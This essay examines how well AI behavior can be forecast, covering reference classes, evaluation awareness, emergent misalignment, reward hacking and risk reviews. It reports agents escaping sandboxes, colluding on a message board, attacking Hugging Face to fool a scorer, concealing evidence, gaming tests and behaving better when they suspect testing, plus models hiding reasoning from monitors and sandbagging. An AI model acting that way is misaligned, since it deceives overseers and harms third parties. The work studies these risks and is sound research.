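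Even a perfect forecast of a model's capability would be of little help in predicting its conduct, because a model that can break into a computer may or may not do so when nobody has asked it to. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Yet the two models went outside the weakened sandbox at almost the same rate, 3.1 and 3.3 percent, and both rates were far below that of the older Mythos 5. A forecast that violations would increase with hacking skill would have been wrong. Capability does limit the harm a model can do, so a forecast that capability will soon rise is a good reason to test conduct again.

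### Which past cases resemble advanced AI?

A forecaster takes the "outside view" by setting aside the details of a case and asking what happened in similar ones. Students, for example, usually predict when they will finish a thesis more accurately by asking how long other students took than by adding up the steps in their own plan. People who study the future of AI have argued for more than 15 years about whether this approach can work for them.

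The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in 2008. Hanson compared the arrival of human-level AI to two earlier speedups in economic growth. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 1,000 years after it, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The first speedup made growth about 250 times as fast, and the second about 65 times. Another in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also expected the gains to be spread widely, as they were in industry, instead of going to a single project.

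Yudkowsky thought these cases were the wrong ones to count. An AI that improves its own design would be changing the thing that produces the improvements, whereas farmers and factory owners did not redesign the human brain. He accepted the outside view for theses, where each new case comes about in much the same way as the old ones. For something with new causes, he recommended a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes to reach general conclusions, without claiming precise numbers or dates. He also complained that people use the outside view to end arguments. Each side names a different set of past cases, and neither can show that its set is the right one.

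Hanson replied that theories deserve trust when people have tested them on many past cases, and that Yudkowsky's account of self-improving AI had not been tested this way. Meehl made essentially the same complaint about clinicians who rely on a doubtful theory. But Hanson's own reference class contains only two changes, and choosing them also required a theory about what makes AI similar to farming. Both men's criticisms of each other are more convincing than their forecasts.

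Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written detailed forecasts of AI progress, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the term "outside view". They apply it to counting similar cases, but also to extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several opinions and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Research on forecasting tournaments supports some of these methods, especially counting similar cases for short-term questions. In Kokotajlo's view, people use the prestige of that research to justify methods it never tested. A forecaster can instead say "I extended METR's trend" or "I counted past growth changes", and others can then ask how well that method has worked.

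Steinhardt has argued for using several comparisons together. Large increases in scale have often given AI systems abilities that smaller systems lacked, so today's models are an incomplete guide to future ones. He suggests also considering humans, as another example of intelligent behavior, and thought experiments about very capable systems. He thinks, though, that findings about current models often carry over to later ones better than critics expect. These comparisons give a forecaster more to consider but no formula for weighting them, so the final forecast is again clinical.

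Companies already have to make this choice when they assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with the company's earlier models, that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment (aims that their developers did not intend). The report also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case the earlier models would be the wrong class. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in the sandbox test shows that at least one tendency can change a great deal within a single line of models.

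Anthropic knows more about its earlier models than anyone else, so there is good reason to let it propose the reference class. But it also wants to sell its new models, and a company that wanted a reassuring number could report one incident in 120 million records instead of one in 47,000. Outsiders can make this harder by asking Anthropic to name the class and explain its choice before anyone tests the new model, and by making their own forecasts from other classes. The test results would then show which choice was better for that model.

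## Can an AI system's past behavior show what it will do in a new situation?

An AI system's past behavior can rule out some actions in a new situation, but it is often consistent with opposite choices. This can be true even if the system is competent and an observer has a perfect record of its past behavior. Real records are also limited because they come mostly from tests, and many current models detect that they may be in a test.

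### Two explanations of the same behavior

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer could learn from an ideal record of an AI's behavior. The observer knows exactly how often each outcome follows each of the AI's decisions and wants to predict what the AI will decide after something changes.

They describe the AI as having a world model, an internal account of what causes what. They use this to describe the AI's behavior and make no claim about how it works inside. They assume that the AI is competent, so it makes the decision with the best average result according to its world model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happens in its training environment. The change is an intervention, which sets something to a fixed value regardless of what would normally determine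 it.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and blood pressure also affects recovery. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. The table shows which treatments work for each type in training. Its last two columns show what two possible world models, A and B, predict if a second drug gives everyone good blood pressure.

| Type | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | What works with the second drug, model A | What works with the second drug, model B |
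|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | Poor | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | Poor | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

In training, treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two, so an AI with either model chooses treatment 1. With the second drug, model A predicts that 80 percent of patients will recover on treatment 1 and 20 percent on treatment 0, so an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1. Model B predicts that 40 percent will recover on treatment 1 and 80 percent on treatment 0, so an AI with model B switches to treatment 0.

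An observer could watch the AI treat a million patients and still not know which it would do. The two models agree about types 1 and 4, who already had good blood pressure, and disagree about the other three types. No patient of those three types had good blood pressure in training, so more of the same data could not show which model was wrong.

### What the observer can still rule out

The record sets some limits. In training, 40 percent of all patients had good blood pressure and recovered on treatment 1. The second drug changes nothing for them, so the AI must expect treatment 1 to work for at least 40 percent. On treatment 0, 20 percent had good blood pressure and recovered. Another 60 percent had poor blood pressure, and the AI might expect treatment 0 to cure all of them once they take the second drug, for a total of 80 percent. The AI might therefore consider treatment 1 as much as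 40 points worse than treatment 0, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The same reasoning shows that the AI might consider treatment 0 as much as 80 points worse than treatment 1, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1.

In a simple case like this, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

(share with good blood pressure who recover on treatment 1) > (share with good blood pressure who recover on treatment 0) + (share with poor blood pressure)

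Suppose instead that 90 percent of the training patients had good blood pressure, and that on treatment 1, 70 percent of all patients both had it and recovered, compared with 30 percent on treatment 0. The AI must then expect at least 70 percent to recover on treatment 1 and at most 40 percent on treatment 0, so it will not choose treatment 0. We can predict this because the new situation was common in training.

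Records from several environments narrow the possibilities further, particularly if experimenters changed some of the relevant conditions. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, the record can't rule out any decision.

Their assumptions mostly make the observer's task easier than it would be in practice. If the AI's beliefs match the training data only roughly, then with one reasonable amount of error, treatment 1 could look 55 points worse to it instead of 40. The AI might also have learned to pursue something that usually accompanies recovery, rather than recovery itself. If the two go together at least 90 percent of the time, treatment 1 could look 64 points worse. If the observer has no idea how the AI's goal relates to the measured outcome, the observer can't rule out anything from the record. This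 seriously limits the use of tests to find out whether an AI has learned the wrong goal.

But the theorem is about certainty, and most forecasters would be satisfied with a good probability. It allows every world model that fits the record, however strange. A doctor who understands the second drug may have good reason to think model B implausible, and Bellot and colleagues show that the limits tighten when the observer knows some of the causal structure. The observer could also look at other medical AIs with similar training. If nearly all of them kept choosing treatment 1 when patients took a second drug, that would be good evidence that this one would too, though not proof.

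### When the record contains only tests

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could play the same role as blood pressure in the example. If the model had this suspicion in every recorded case and never in real use, the record would contain no cases like those a forecaster cares about. The theorem would then rule out nothing, no matter how many tests the developer ran.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models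 rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a cautious model might do so during much of its ordinary work. If it raised the possibility in 96 percent of real tasks too, its suspicion would not distinguish the tests from real use, and the test record would be a better guide than the 96 percent figure suggests.

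We also need to know whether awareness of being tested changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness had influenced a choice in 43 percent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. These figures come from an AI judge that scored another system's review of each audit. Anthropic says very little, cheema complains, about whether awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test and adds a sentence saying so has changed its behavior, but not in a way that matters much for safety.

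### Experiments that change awareness

The best way to measure the effect is to change only the model's awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the blogger peralice did this by adding one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
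|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. If Fable 5.2 usually notices when it is being tested, its test results could make it look much more honest than it is in real use. But peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls the results very tentative. Telling a model that someone is measuring its behavior may also work as a hint to behave well, which is not quite the same as making it aware of a test. And the experiment increased the model's awareness, while a forecaster would like to know how the model behaves when it has no idea it is being tested.

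*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make two models less aware of being tested by altering their internal activity. The researchers were looking for self-preservation bias, a tendency to favor the model's own survival. If the models had been hiding this bias during tests, it should have become more common, but it did not in either model. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the rate of self-preserving behavior was 33.2 percent without any change, and it fell to 22.4 and 27.0 percent when the researchers pushed awareness in opposite directions.

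Since both changes lowered the rate, awareness probably wasn't the main reason for the drop. Altering a model's internal activity can also disturb other things. The result is still evidence that models don't generally behave worse when they don't suspect a test, though it may be weak evidence about a newer model such as Fable 5.2.

### Is evaluation awareness a broken leg?

Meehl's broken leg was an objective fact, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. AISI has not measured how often they do this in ordinary use. Mentioning a test is therefore fairly good evidence that a model is aware of it, but not mentioning one is weaker evidence that the model suspects nothing.

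Evaluation awareness also has a far less certain effect on behavior than a broken leg does. When peralice told Fable 5.2 about the benchmark, it still cheated 7 percent of the time, and when it wasn't told, it behaved honestly in about two-thirds of the runs.

Unlike a broken leg, which affects every moviegoer the same way, awareness affects some models differently from others. The same sentence had very different effects on Fable 5.1 and 5.2, successive versions of one model. The effect may also depend on the kind of misconduct. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 rarely took the planted shortcuts but seemed to exaggerate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. An experiment on cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how awareness affects other misconduct, such as attempts to copy files without permission.

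Finally, a forecaster has to rely on a doubtful theory to predict whether a model will behave better or worse when it knows it is being tested. It could plausibly behave better because it has learned that testers penalize misconduct, or worse because it treats the test as a game in which breaking the rules harms nobody.

Evaluation awareness therefore has none of the four features as strongly as a broken leg does. It also isn't rare. If a model suspects a test in nearly every recorded case, awareness is a general difference between those cases and real use, which is more like applying a parole formula at a new prison than like one professor breaking a leg.

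If a model may suspect that it is being tested, a forecaster should usually adjust the failure rate from tests instead of discarding it. Suppose a model fails in 1 of 1,000 tests. The forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it fails five times as often when it doesn't suspect a test, and a 70 percent chance that the rate stays the same. The expected rate in real use is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.2 failures per 1,000. That is still low, but it is more than double the test rate, which can justify additional precautions if the failures are very harmful.

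### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, agents it had meant to isolate from one another began to communicate. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. An unreleased research model drove most of it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

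The agents knew that they were in an evaluation, and this gave them a reason to misbehave rather than restraining them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR found that they recognized the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and took part anyway.

Earlier tests had given some warning. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR nevertheless considered it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had found such behavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies.

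That judgment now looks too optimistic. The attack on Hugging Face was over by July 13, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19, according to its report. METR's testing in June, though, had focused on what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do. METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might just be better at hiding them. This makes a good test record harder to interpret, since an honest model or a model skilled at deception could produce it.

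OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, reported that in tests the GPT-5.6 models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. Within four days, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's working systems. The test result may still have been correct, because it didn't cover the unreleased model or hundreds of agents sharing what they learned. But a forecaster who used it to predict what OpenAI's agents might do that week would have been badly misled.

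Other records contained much closer precedents. Agents in training had been leaving messages for one another in shared storage since May. In late June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in the same kind of evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity made the storage system unavailable. OpenAI took it offline and made changes, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI now says that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

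Past behavior was informative, but only to someone who counted the right cases. Agents of any kind that had access to the shared storage and a task they couldn't finish were a better guide to what GPT-5.6 would do than its own test results, though those were the more obvious place to look. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. This pattern is much easier to see in hindsight.

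Expert judgment did not do especially well either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, knew the basic facts from OpenAI's first announcement when she began, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes five things she still got wrong. She had expected a few agents breaking out separately to steal answers. She found large teams studying the scorer, with some agents risking failure on their own tasks to help the others and some trying to alter the records of what they had done. One expert's surprises are a small sample, but they show how easily a plausible causal story can miss the main features of a new kind of event.

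The investigation can't show how likely such an event was. METR looked closely at a single week, could not run the main model, and relied heavily on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to read the enormous transcripts. It also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's own incident that summer as one of several in the field. Forecasters now have a small set of similar cases, though the circumstances differed.

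### Do test results match real use?

A developer can address these problems by making tests more realistic and more varied. In the medical example, this means adding patients with good blood pressure to the record. Test material from real users also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one such method, which OpenAI uses. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. They measure how often the replacements break the rules. After release, they can compare these rates with those in real use.

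Across different kinds of misconduct, forecast and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. This strong result mainly shows that the method can tell common misconduct from rare misconduct. As with the parole formula, the correlation would be the same if every forecast were three times too high.

Comparing the method with simpler forecasts is a more demanding test. For six of nine kinds of prohibited content, it was more accurate than a forecast based on failure rates from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The researchers also compared it with a forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

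| Change in the real rate | Simulation more accurate than the old model's rate |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 3 of 9 comparisons |
| At least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 comparisons |

Overall, the simulation did better in only 11 of 20 comparisons. But it did best when behavior had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. When little had changed, a prediction of no change was hard to beat.

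The GPT-5.6 Sol system card forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy and that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's use and compared the results with its actual behavior. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of only 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 12.

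That check is reassuring about the simulation, but it is easier than a real forecast because it uses an old model and that model's own conversations. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method. In its research, most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product rather than from changes in what people asked. A developer may be able to reduce those differences by copying the product more carefully, but it has little control over what people ask.

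These results are good evidence that realistic tests can predict fairly common misconduct in ordinary conversations. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures, which may never appear in a sample of that size. They are also much weaker evidence about agents, because replacing the last reply in a conversation doesn't show what a model would do over several hours with access to a computer, where each action changes the situation it faces next.

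Tests of agents also have to avoid causing real damage. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated customers. Nubank can run 100 simulated cases in under ten minutes, and these tests have exposed faults before any customer encountered them. But when an agent tries to do something with lasting effects, the test returns an invented response instead of carrying out the action. So Nubank learns what the agent tries to do, but not how it reacts to lasting changes in the bank's systems.

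Realistic conditions can also make an agent look safer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack the surrounding computer systems during the same hacking evaluation. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. A forecast based on the original evaluation would therefore have greatly exaggerated the danger from ordinary use. But peralice's results suggest that tests make Fable 5.2 look too safe. A developer can't correct for both errors by assuming that models generally behave better, or generally behave worse, during tests.

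## Can examining an AI system's internals improve predictions of its behavior?

Examining a model's internals can improve some predictions, particularly about how further training will change its behavior. But researchers have mostly shown this in cases where they already knew the outcome, and one of the most accurate forecasts of when training will go wrong uses no internal measurements. There is much less evidence about capable models in situations unlike their tests.

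### What researchers measure

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something people can recognize, such as sarcasm. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out one step of the model's computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes, for example, a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If the text so far is "A B C A B", the circuit finds the earlier "A B" and predicts the C that followed it.

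A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers often train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Someone then has to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Researchers usually combine these measurements with a formula, so the resulting forecasts draw on the model's mechanism but are statistical, not clinical.

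### A result that experts did not expect

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several finished models, training them further on a narrow set of 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user wrote "hey I feel bored", OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a large dose of sleeping pills, according to Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that other answers encouraged users to harm themselves or declared that AI should enslave humans.

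This effect is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational material. The code's apparent purpose therefore seems to have mattered more than its flaws.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The researchers rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in. Overall, they rated the real results highly surprising, especially the models' mentions of Hitler and their hostility to humans. After publication, many people on Twitter said they had expected the results. *On Emergent Misalignment* reproduces one such exchange, in which team member Owain Evans points to the survey. Evans later told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

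The survey is a useful test of judgment informed by mechanism because these researchers knew a lot about how models are trained and gave their answers in advance. But Evans calls it a little survey, and it measured surprise instead of probability, so someone who was surprised by a result could still have given it a 10 percent chance.

Past cases would probably not have helped much either. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on generally harmful examples can misalign a model, and that even harmless examples can weaken its alignment somewhat (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). A forecaster who knew this might have predicted slightly weaker safeguards after training on bad code, but not answers expressing a wish to enslave people.

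Once the result was famous, people could make the opposite mistake of expecting the effect in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open-source models consistently showed it, so someone who predicted it for all 12 would have been wrong about most of them. Larger models tended to be more severely affected, with a correlation of .67 between size and severity. Size is therefore a fairly good predictor of severity, and using it doesn't require examining a model's internals.

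### The "toxic persona"

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first showed that fine-tuning on data other than code could also produce it. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

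They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning and kept 1,000 candidates. To test whether each candidate affected behavior, they added its pattern to the activations, or subtracted it, while a model was answering. They looked for features that made the original model misbehave when added and made a misaligned model behave better when subtracted.

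Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most influential was one that Wang and colleagues called a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its average activation separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones and sometimes rose before the models' sampled answers showed any misalignment.

This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behavior, but weaker evidence that it can forecast the behavior. Wang and colleagues chose the features by studying misaligned models, then used them to classify models from the same set of experiments, which is a little like testing a formula on the cases used to build it. The problem may be small, because studying a single misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant features.

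A developer also has to fine-tune the model before measuring the feature. By then, the developer could ask it the 44 questions instead. The internal measurement is most useful when it gives an earlier warning or when the model's answers are misleading.

It is also unclear how many kinds of misconduct the feature would reveal. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes the related point that two models can have the same overall rate of misaligned answers on behavioral tests and be misaligned in entirely different ways. A forecaster who predicts only the overall rate would miss this difference, whether using internal or external evidence.

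### Forecasts made before fine-tuning

A developer deciding whether to fine-tune a model needs a way to predict the results beforehand. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterward.

Researchers recorded the model's activations as it read each test question, measured how strongly these lined up with 150 randomly chosen activation patterns, and fitted a formula to the 150 measurements. The formula accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in the later alignment scores on questions not used to fit it. The two question sets had 320 and 1,414 items, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

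For comparison, they also looked at how safely the original pre-trained model, before any training as an assistant, answered the same questions. Its scores had an average correlation of .30 with those of the misaligned models, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation. The activations seem to have been more informative, but the comparison was unfair because they provided 150 variables and the original model's scores provided one. A formula that used only the topic of each question might also have done well.

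The formula predicted only which questions a misaligned model would answer worst, not whether fine-tuning would misalign the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same model's scores differ after fine-tuning on different data, so its activations before fine-tuning can't fully explain the scores.

Another method uses persona vectors to examine the training examples. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice. Barez and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that comparing training data with such a vector can identify examples likely to produce the trait. A developer could then remove those examples before training, but the method only covers traits that someone has thought to look for.

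### How well does interpretability meet the three conditions?

Forecasting from theory requires access to the major causes, accurate measurement and a well-corroborated theory. Interpretability researchers have far better access than psychologists, because they can record every activation in a model and change any of them. But they often don't know which activations matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that, among the features that changed most during fine-tuning, most seemed unrelated to alignment, and many tracked things such as the structure of the conversation. Still, the same few meaningful groups changed in every model: features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while features for refusal and empathy became weaker.

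Some major causes of a model's behavior are outside the model. An engineer could have closely studied the activations of one agent in the Hugging Face attack without learning about the shared storage or the unsolved tasks.

Researchers can measure a model's activations very accurately, but they measure its features much less well. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model, so it can miss features the model uses and include features the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers find no deception circuit in such an approximation, the original model may still have one. This is a serious problem for reassuring forecasts, which often depend on not finding something.

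Theories about a model's internals are good for some small mechanisms. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied a circuit that continues repeated sequences. It formed during a short period of training, when the models' ability to learn from earlier text also improved sharply. The researchers then changed the models' design so that the circuit could form more easily. With this change, larger models developed the ability earlier, and the smallest models developed it when they otherwise never did. The theory passed a demanding test, but on a far simpler question than whether an agent will break into a computer.

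Researchers agree less about the cause of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning might activate a harmful persona, or it might make the model forget some of its safety training, so that earlier behavior returns. Evans has suggested in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the training rewards malice in one area and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. These explanations are partly compatible but could lead to different predictions about which training data are dangerous.

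*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one of the stronger tests of the persona explanation. The researchers identified the relevant part of the model before any misaligned version existed, then altered it and compared the effects with those of random changes. This makes it less likely that the explanation was merely fitted to the result afterwards.

Most other evidence is weaker in this respect. Barez and colleagues write that nearly all demonstrations of internal early-warning signs are retrospective. Researchers find a sign that seems to matter in a finished model, then look for it in copies saved earlier in training. Meehl would have called this postdiction. A researcher who has seen the outcome can choose among millions of features, and some are bound to have changed at about the right time by chance.

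### Predicting reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a model learning to write programs might tamper with the tests that check them. Developers want to predict when this will happen so they can change or stop the training.

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the first model's answers. Abahana compared copies of a model saved at successive points in training and counted a change as reward hacking if the score rose while an outside measure of quality fell. Barez and colleagues report that a formula predicted future reward hacking with a ROC-AUC of 0.82. Its inputs included how uncertain the scoring model was, how far the trained model had drifted from its starting point, and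 how varied its answers were.

ROC-AUC is the same measure that Mossman used for forecasts of violence. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of real cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged at every alarm threshold. A value of 0.82 here means that, 82 percent of the time, a case that led to reward hacking gets a higher score than one that didn't.

A developer can't tell from this AUC alone how often an alarm will be right. A predictor with this AUC might catch 74 percent of real cases while flagging 26 percent of harmless ones. If 50 of 1,000 cases lead to reward hacking, it would catch 37 of them and raise 247 false alarms, so only 13 percent of its alarms would be correct. That may be good enough if an alarm only prompts someone to look more closely, but not if it stops an expensive training run.

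The inputs also have little to do with features or circuits. Measures such as the variety of a model's answers describe training and its results, and a developer can calculate them without understanding how the model works.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used behavior alone to forecast the onset of reward hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. How often a model hacked before training was not enough to predict onset, because some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

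SimHack simulates training. For each programming task, it stores the probabilities that the model will solve the task correctly, hack it or do something else. It randomly draws a set of attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities, including those for other tasks, according to what the attempts would have taught the model. It repeats this for the length of the training. Deng and colleagues estimated the size of the adjustments from a few real training runs.

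Details of the training matter, including the number of attempts per task. A model that hacks a task in 2 percent of attempts has a 28 percent chance of finding the hack at least once in 16 attempts and a 73 percent chance in 64. Once the model finds the hack, training can reward it and make it more common. The experiments confirmed that more attempts per task led to earlier hacking.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten training runs of a small model and used it to forecast the results of eight training plans for a model almost seven times as large. They compared its forecasts with estimates based on five real runs of each plan.

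| Method | Typical error in predicted onset | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking of plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | .85 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | .67 |

The real runs probably did worse because the onset of hacking varies a lot between runs of the same plan, so five runs give only a rough estimate. Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose a better order for the training tasks, and real runs in that order went almost twice as long before hacking became dominant.

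SimHack resembles a physics-based weather model more than an expert's causal story. It uses an explicit account of how rewards change behavior, and anyone who runs it with the same settings should get much the same forecast. But the new plans used tasks from the same pool as the old ones, with two known loopholes and a detector that could recognize the hacks, so these results don't show whether SimHack could forecast a kind of cheating that nobody had seen before.

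### Would internal measurements improve a good behavioral forecast?

None of these studies settles whether internal measurements improve on forecasts made from information that is easier to get. To test this fairly, researchers would start with the best formula based on behavior and other easily observed facts, such as the model's size and training data, then add the internal measurements and see whether the forecasts improved. They would have to use new kinds of training data and new families of models, because a feature that predicts behavior in one set of experiments may not do so elsewhere.

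Existing research gives reasons to expect mixed results. Barez and colleagues conclude that current interpretability methods struggle to generalize when conditions change, and say that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. On the related task of steering a model's behavior, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that even simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders. Although steering differs from forecasting, this result is a good reason to compare every internal method with a simple alternative.

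If internal measurements have an advantage, it is probably in cases where behavior is misleading, for example because a model suspects it is being tested. A developer could build a predictor using models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide misconduct, since the researchers know what those models are hiding. But models that learned to hide misconduct in some other way might have different internals, which is again a reference-class problem.

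### "It cannot" and "it would not"

Developers have to judge the risk from their models now, whether or not they have such predictors. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. It had rated the risk as very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

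The reviewers' judgment is a clinical prediction, and the outcome they were judging is so rare that their accuracy is hard to measure. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions.

The reviewers relied more on what the models couldn't do than on what they wouldn't do. This is usually safer, because a model without the skill to carry out an attack will fail whatever its goals and whether or not it suspects a test. Meehl's two examples differ in the same way. A broken leg makes it hard for the professor to get to the movies, however much he wants to go, while the forecast about the patient with a "mother-figure" problem depends on what he will want to do.

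But it is harder to establish that a model can't do something than that a person has a broken leg. Testers see only that the model failed, and it might have succeeded with better tools, more time or more attempts. For example, OpenAI tested what its GPT-5.6 models could do alone, and the results did not indicate that hundreds of its agents would break into Hugging Face together.

A model could also fail a test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but it lists the possibility as a limitation of its assessment. Anyone who concludes from a failed test that a model can't do something is assuming that the model tried, and therefore that it would not deceive the testers.

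Even a correct judgment of this kind can quickly go out of date. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered how much Anthropic's models could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

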